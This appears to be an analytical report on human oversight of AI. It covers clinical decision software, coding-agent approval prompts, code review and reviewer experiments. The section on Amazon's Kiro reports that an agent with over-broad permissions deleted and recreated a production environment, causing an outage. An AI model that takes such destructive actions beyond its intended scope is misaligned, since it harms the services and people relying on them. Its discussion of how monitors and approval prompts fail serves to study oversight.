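The FDA did not issue final guidance on the criteria until 2022, four years after Epic released its model. Critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

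The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, as it usually does for more than minor changes. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the new guidance does not mention AI specifically.

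In one of its main changes, the new version more explicitly allows software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options to qualify, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. This makes the exemption more practical, since sometimes only one option makes sense. But a clinician who sees one answer has no alternatives to compare it with, and may be more prone to automation bias, the subject of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

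The fourth criterion still requires the software to show the basis for its recommendations. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* describes what clinicians should see, including relevant patient information and anything known or unknown that bears on the recommendation. A clinician who gets a sepsis alert can test the conclusion by examining the patient, but that doesn't show how the model reached it, and it doesn't help when the model has missed a case.

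Epic's model probably falls outside the exemption because a sepsis alert is meant for urgent decisions, and time-critical use can bring software under FDA oversight (JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*). In May 2026 the FDA cleared a comparable alert, developed at Johns Hopkins University, as a device. Its lead developer, Suchi Saria, said no other cleared product monitors patients for sepsis before a clinician suspects it (HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026)).

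If Saria is right, Epic's alert had by then been used in hospitals for eight years without clearance. This does not establish that Epic relied on the exemption or that the FDA agreed that it applied. The Johns Hopkins clearance also does not prove that every sepsis alert needs clearance. Developers have another reason to seek it, because it helps hospitals claim Medicare and Medicaid payments for using the tool.

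### Why the repair took until 2022

The history only loosely fits the second claim, that a developer does less to correct a system when somebody checks its output. For four years, clinicians decided whether to act on a poor model's alerts, and by ignoring false alarms they may have kept its errors from causing the kind of visible harm that forces a repair. But Boeing explained in writing that it left a design alone because the crew could manage the fault, and there is no similar statement from Epic, which defended its model mainly by arguing that it worked.

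The lack of accuracy data explains the delay at least as well. Until June 2021, a hospital that had not tested the model itself had little evidence of its accuracy other than Epic's figures. A hospital in that position cannot reward a more accurate model, which is the problem of hidden accuracy that De Chiara and colleagues described.

The order of events also favours this explanation. Outsiders published the model's error rates in June 2021, and Epic released a replacement 17 months later. Clinicians reviewed the alerts both before and after the publication, so their presence cannot by itself account for the change. Epic may already have been working on a replacement, and better modelling methods may have helped. Still, criticism in a leading medical journal is more likely to have prompted the change than anything individual doctors did with their alerts.

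The two explanations may be connected. Hospitals might have tested the model sooner if no clinician had been there to catch its mistakes, but none of the evaluations examined why hospitals hadn't.

Some hospitals kept using the first version even after the error rates were published. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic had by then corrected the flaw, so the organisations that had not switched were responsible for the delay. The cost of training the new version on local data may have deterred them. Their doctors may also have learned to ignore the bad alert, which would give the hospitals little reason to replace it.

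### Disclosure rules that end in December 2026

US regulators briefly required developers to provide some of the missing information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. A rule ONC introduced in 2023, which took effect at the start of 2025, covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified systems.

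For each tool, the developer must give hospitals "source attributes", often called a model card, describing how it developed, trained and validated the tool, as Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains. The developer must also manage the tool's risks.

In December 2025 the office proposed dropping these duties, along with many other certification requirements. It published the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 first proposed, but it ends both the model-card and risk-management duties from 28 December 2026. Developers of tools that count as medical devices will still have to meet the FDA's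 requirements.

ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves (Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)). Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones.

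ONC's finding raises a question about the exemption in the Cures Act, which requires software to be designed so that clinicians can review the basis for its advice. A model card describes how a tool performed in general, whereas the exemption concerns the reasons for a particular recommendation. But if clinicians have no time to read model cards, they may not often study those reasons either.

A model card can be useful even if no doctor reads it at the bedside, because a hospital's purchasing staff or an outside researcher might. But a card might not have revealed the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model. Epic's documents already reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hospitals learned that the model did worse on Michigan's patients only because researchers there tested it.

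## AI agents: approval prompts, code review and warnings to check the output

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Its reviewer is usually the person who gave it the task. That person may have no training in checking the work, and often delegated the task to save time. AI companies give users the job of checking in three ways: permission prompts before an agent acts, human review of code that an agent wrote, and notices that answers may be wrong.

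### Where users have to check

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, makes typical use of permission prompts. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, the default was that "every file write and bash command asks for approval", according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Bash is a command line through which an agent can do nearly anything on the computer that its user can. OpenAI's Codex asks for approval less often, because it works by default in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, and asks only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, according to flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026).

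In code review, a practice much older than AI, a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, call this review "the primary control surface" for the quality of AI-produced code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that organisations often treat line-by-line reading as the main form of human oversight, but cites a programmer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. To keep up, a colleague reviewing full-time, 40 hours a week, would have to read 250 to 500 lines an hour.

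Warnings to check the output are the least restrictive of these arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that commercial chatbot providers disclose that their systems can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information. It found that guidelines and interface messages use verbs such as "audit", "review" and "double-check". A general notice doesn't stop anything or indicate which answer is wrong, so a user who took it seriously would have to check everything. An answer can also look reliable despite the notice. The paper cites studies in which users mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for signs of accuracy.

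### What users do with permission prompts

Approval prompts can cause automation complacency. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that constantly clicking through its own prompts leads to "approval fatigue", in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands. That figure combines people who turned off every prompt with people who dismissed one kind of prompt once, so it doesn't measure what share of actions went unchecked. The company also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which is easier to interpret because the user has already opted out of approving actions when the agent starts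 work.

Anthropic also tested people who kept the approval prompts. They caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check caught 89%. If people caught 13.6% of all errors, an increase of about 16% in the agent's errors would cancel the benefit of having a reviewer. They probably catch more than that, since a disguised command is harder to catch than most mistakes.

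Anthropic's data from actual use show a smaller gap. Serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users may have chosen different modes for different work, which could explain part of the difference. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can run with fewer interruptions. Still, it would be unlikely to publish these figures if it wanted to rely on the user as a safeguard.

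### An experiment with 36 people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report an independent experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

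Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. With a reviewer who catches errors at that rate, the public would still be worse off than with no reviewer if the developer let errors grow by more than about 65%.

Very few participants simply waved the code through. The table shows how far they got on the tasks with a silent defect.

| What the participant did | Tasks (out of 71) |
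|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more fixes came about in other ways. The largest drop is between the top two rows, where people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the problem but didn't realize what it meant.

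In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they checked properly. The time spent on a task was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

Halfway through the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants chose better what to check, rather than checking more often. This result is more encouraging than the older finding that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. However, some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks, and one participant said that seeing the results had made them suspect a trap.

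Participants seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The average detection rate of 39% could be too high or too low for ordinary work. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and people would probably be less suspicious of an agent that is usually right. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and a professional who knows the product might do better. Detection was 17% among self-described beginners and 57% among advanced programmers,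 but those groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Code review when agents write most of the code

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company as agents took over most of the code writing. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

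| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

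The company met its target, with output per developer rising to 2.09 times its earlier level. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, because correct code may need no comment. But the company had a target for output and none for review, and largely the same people wrote the code and had to review it.

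If human review had been catching many serious faults, more of them should have got through as review declined. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within two weeks, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate stayed roughly level, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%.

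Those results have at least three possible explanations. Human review may never have caught much, AI reviewers may have made up for its decline, or the measures may be too coarse to show the damage. He and colleagues take the findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out other harms, since a revert count misses undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The second explanation needs evidence from elsewhere, and a study cited by Kamalı and colleagues offers only limited support. People reviewing with AI help in that study found more minor issues but no more severe ones.

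The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending on AI tools. Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The typical gap between these and AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. The gap may therefore have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how colleagues treat AI-written code.

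*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. They were approved faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members, even though outsiders know the code less well. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by humans, and takes this as a sign that reviewers engage with them more. He et al. likewise found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones by the same author, along with a longer wait between first review and merging.

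Reviewers therefore seem mostly to have too much AI-written code to review, rather than to trust it more than a colleague's. Programmers doubt that review catches everything. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported in *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

### The case that users cannot carry the burden

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of Data & Society use such findings to argue about who should do the work of oversight. They claim that "the onus of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users" and that products almost entirely lack the mechanisms users would need.

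Oversight is difficult partly because the user has two jobs. Someone who asks an agent to fix a website wants the website fixed, but must also judge whether each command is safe, whether the plan makes sense and what could go wrong later. The information needed to judge these things is long, technical and scattered across the agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls, and it arrives faster than people can read it, so users look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues draw on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Participants who missed silent defects often made the assumption about tests.

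They make the bolder claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who oversee agents become less able to do so. They extend Bainbridge's point about fading manual skills to beginners, who may never acquire the skill they need to check an agent.

The evidence for this part is thinner. It includes users' own accounts of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how many errors reviewers catch. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse at catching defects than occasional users. The study was small and did not follow anyone over time, so it is weak evidence against the claim, but it does not support a rapid decline in this ability.

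Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the system itself worse. Developers commonly train models on people's approval and judge deployed agents partly by how often users reject their work. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent, developers will take those approvals as evidence of success, and training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Developers can learn about faults from a reviewer's corrections, but they are misled when the reviewer approves a faulty result, so faults could persist even at a company that fully intends to fix them. They present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

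They ask developers and employers to share the work. An agent might have the user record a decision before it shows its recommendation, or present related changes together instead of asking about each one. Employers could rotate reviewers, plant known errors as in Yin and colleagues' payment scheme, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, though the firm that He and colleagues studied would have opposed dropping them.

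Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they come. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that few users study them closely. They add that no interface can make up for a reviewer who lacks the expertise or has been approving things for hours.

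Their strongest point is that users have too much material to review and lack the means to deal with it, which holds even if nobody's skills decline. But "almost entirely on users" is an overstatement for some products, because developers also build sandboxes and automated checks. Several developers have moved towards these because approvals work badly.

### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

Blame is hard to assign when an agent does damage with permissions a person gave it. Amazon's engineers use Kiro, a coding assistant the company launched in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro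 make certain changes. The agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon answered in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

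Both sides accept that a disruption in December was confined to one system and involved an AI tool. Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reproduces a statement in which Amazon called the tool's involvement a "coincidence". The two sides disagree about the cause and about a second incident. Amazon told the newspaper that the user was at fault "in both instances" and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its later post, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Those statements are compatible if the second incident affected only something outside AWS.

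Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, according to Particle's *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. It also normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a mistake had made broader than expected (Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*). The agent had enough access that the usual safeguard did not apply, so the problem was apparently not a tired reviewer who clicked "approve".

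Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's account can both be true. Somebody set the permissions too broadly, and Kiro then did its task in a destructive way. Amazon is right that any tool with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't explain why Kiro did. A careful engineer with the same access might well have looked for something less drastic. The evidence on either side is limited, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells the tool it was defending.

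The case only partly resembles a moral crumple zone. Blaming the user protected Kiro's reputation, but the user had real control over the permissions and worked for the company that made the tool, so Amazon could not pass the consequences to an outsider. According to Particle, AWS later added mandatory reviews and training. These measures also rely on people and, like Tesla's first Autopilot recall, leave open whether the product itself changed.

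In March 2026 Amazon disputed another Financial Times report, this time about failures on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and again named user error, but added that its systems had let the error have "broader impact than it should have". The point about its systems is more useful than the one about user error, because people will go on making such errors and the company can limit the damage.

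### Replacing approvals with other safeguards

Several developers have given users alternatives to approving every step, which suggests that a reviewer's presence does not always make developers complacent. Anthropic offered a sandbox in which Claude Code can work without asking each time, although the company says this takes a lot of upkeep because users must configure each new capability. Cline, another coding agent, lets users choose which categories of action need approval, according to flowhat.

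Anthropic went further with auto mode, taking back some of the checking it had left to users by having automated safeguards examine each action before it runs. It made auto mode the default in August 2026 for individual subscribers and teams, while large companies and users of its programming interface still had to opt in. A user's existing permission rules still apply before the automated check, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code. For example, a rule approving every Python command no longer exempts those commands from the check.

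Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has drawn a similar conclusion about approvals. He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start by doing a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. His comments came about four months after Amazon defended Kiro partly by pointing out that it asks for authorisation.

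Brandwine described a remedy that changes the agent's behaviour. An agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. This sounds much like Kiro's reported behaviour, though Hembree's article does not connect the two. Amazon found that explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding it. If that is right, the company worked on the fault and did not just leave it to reviewers.

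He also proposed "accountability end to end", under which every agent has its own identity and a person remains responsible for what it does, even if nobody approves the individual steps. Hembree observes that Amazon would profit if customers ran thousands of agents without waiting for people, which is one reason for caution. Another is that a person who answers for an agent without seeing its actions could end up with less control than the reviewer had and the same share of the blame. Whether that is fair depends on what the person can decide beforehand, such as which systems the agent may access.

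Users don't seem to want constant prompts either. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 preferred to check in at important milestones, and two more wanted to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Fewer, better-placed checks might therefore be both more convenient and safer.

### Whether developers fix less because users check

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives the broadest picture of how developers rely on people. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in use or in pilot projects and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Of the agents surveyed, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmarks, relying instead on methods such as expert feedback or comparisons between versions.

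Pan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable benchmarks, which are hard to build for specialised work, though a critic could read it as developers leaving the testing to people. Teams also said they often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is at hand to catch them. They deliberately limited what agents could do, to keep them controllable, and still named reliability as their biggest challenge. These answers suggest that the teams see errors as their own problem, though developers would be unlikely to tell researchers otherwise.

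The sample probably leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and agents have changed a lot since 2025. More importantly, an expert who tests an agent during development helps the developer find faults, whereas a customer who approves the finished agent's actions may only contain them.

Neither this survey nor the studies by He and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether developers fix fewer faults because users review the output. Direct evidence on that question still seems to be missing for AI agents. Anthropic's repair records from before and after August 2026 might provide some, because from then on the user was no longer the default check on each action for many of its customers. A study of those records would have to account for improvements in the models and changes in what users ask for.

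## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a model's errors

Reviewers sometimes reject correct answers, so they can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers. Those overrides introduce errors in 2.7% of all cases. If the reviewer corrects 40% of the model's errors, another 6% of cases stay wrong, and the final answer is wrong 8.7% of the time. If she corrects only 20%, the final answer is wrong 10.7% of the time, which is worse than the model alone.

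The reviewer must catch 27% of the model's errors to make up for the correct answers she changes to wrong ones. That threshold rises quickly as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers she could get wrong.

| Model's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 1% | Cannot break even |

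If a model is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer catches every error, the two together would still be wrong in about 3% of cases, because the reviewer would override some of the model's correct answers.

These figures assume the developer spends the same on accuracy with or without a reviewer. In the earlier worked example, lower spending alone meant the reviewer had to catch about 55% of errors. The figures also count all errors as equally harmful. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary second look, so a reviewer who overrides too often may still be worth having. A deployer therefore needs to know both the detection rate and the rate of wrong overrides, but experiments don't always report both.

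### Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

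| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still correctly categorized fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If these rates held across the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced readers would have been right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced group would have done better, and only slightly, than a reader who accepted every suggestion.

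The experiment can't show how much of this was automation bias, because the researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify even without AI. But the inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger, a sign that the suggestion influenced them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI system.

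Radiologists also miss more cancers when the software misses them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also looked less often and for less time at the cancers the AI had missed. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based account of automation bias predicts this pattern, which matters for any alert system that, like Epic's sepsis model, gives no warning when it misses a case.

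### Physicians and a model that got steadily worse

A model can also deteriorate after a hospital has come to trust it, for example because the hospital's patients or equipment change. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's advice. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten sounds, then 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

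The participants classified 81% of the first ten sounds correctly, so they were wrong almost twice as often as the system they were supposed to check. In the second and third blocks they did better than the system, so they caught some of its errors, but they did worse than people who classified the same sounds without advice.

In the last block, participants were right 58% of the time. Because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, they also caught 58% of the system's errors. They would have caught about half by ignoring the system and tossing a coin. The researchers had also paired each sound in this block with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. That may have alerted some participants and confused others, so the 58% does not measure the effect of wrong advice alone.

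Most participants did not notice that the system was becoming less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned the decline without a prompt, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. A hospital that expects its doctors to report a deteriorating model might therefore wait a long time to hear about it, even if the doctors override some of the model's mistakes.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who classified each sound before seeing the advice became less confident over the experiment, although their unaided accuracy did not fall. The evidence is weak, because participants' confidence in their final answers and their trust in the system each fell by about a third of a point on the rating scales.

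### Recruiters who worked less with a better model

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI can make the human and AI perform worse together. In his formal model, a recruiter sees an AI prediction before deciding whether to hire a candidate. She can rely on the prediction or check carefully, which takes effort but always gives the right answer.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. She checks only if the AI's prediction leaves the candidate's chance of being good between 20% and 80%. If it puts the chance at 85%, she hires without checking and accepts a 15% risk of being wrong. A more precise AI leaves her undecided less often, so she checks fewer candidates. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she always checks, or with a perfect one, because she never needs to check. She makes mistakes only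 in between, so over part of that range a more precise AI leads to worse decisions. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they try hard. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this would change the shape of the curve, but he expects the dip in decision quality to remain.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only the candidates' mathematical ability, which the OECD had tested in an international survey. This gave him a correct answer for each candidate, which studies of hiring usually lack. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had.

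Recruiters with a higher-quality AI judged candidates less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Those with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved over time.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but their independent judgment did harm when the AI was perfect, because every override was a mistake. In Dratsch's study, more experienced radiologists also resisted wrong advice better. Together, the two studies suggest that the value of an independent-minded reviewer depends heavily on how often the system is wrong.

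The abstract of Dell'Acqua's recruiter study claims that recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI. It does not claim that they did worse than recruiters with no AI, though people sometimes retell the study that way. For example, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which adds "or no AI at all" to the comparison.

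The result also bears on developers' incentives. If reviewers relax enough to cancel out an AI model's improvement, buyers gain little from it and have little reason to pay more. A developer could then lose the incentive to improve the AI model even if buyers can see exactly how accurate it is. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, that visibility restored the incentive.

### Errors that people catch and errors they miss

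How many errors people catch also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in the same task. Each worker saw ten tables, each with one suggested value, and marked the values correct or incorrect. To test the effect of first impressions, the researchers made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect. Four of the other seven were incorrect.

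Workers caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They could see both kinds of mistake by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the definitions of the emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

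Overall, workers handled about two-thirds of the last seven suggestions correctly, while accepting every suggestion would have been correct for three of the seven, or 43%. Review clearly helped here, but mainly because the supposed AI was wrong so often. If a model were right 90% of the time, reviewers who wrongly rejected one in ten of its correct values would add errors in 9% of cases, nearly matching the model's own error rate of 10%.

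The benefits clerk faces the kind of error that is harder to catch, because a model that misjudges people with irregular wages is applying a wrong rule to correct figures.

Workers who began with three wrong suggestions did no better on the other seven than those who began with three correct ones. Three tables may be too few to build or destroy trust, and a worker who uses a system for a few minutes can't develop the complacency of a pilot who has monitored one for years.

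### Studies in which few people switched to a wrong answer

Some studies report much lower rates of deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI system. Such estimates help determine whether a sample contains the 25% tumour cells required for a DNA test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

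Across 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The harmful switches made up 7% of all estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues say is in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. More people ended up on the wrong side of the line even as their estimates improved, which can happen when many cases lie close to the line.

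The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so the share of the AI's errors that experts accepted must be higher. However, no expert made a second estimate without AI, and some would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

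In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. The other 92% of cadets' trials could include errors they missed, because the study did not count it as deference when a cadet had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI then recommended the same one.

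A similar problem affects the study's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as aversion to algorithms. They counted advice as rejected if participants did not change their answer. The number of trials in the analysis is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with an AI adviser, so the 45% probably includes many trials in which participants were right from the start and agreed with the advice.

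Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate of harmful switching, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, while the public answered 52%, hardly better than guessing, and people who can do a task need less advice. But the difference in harmful switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

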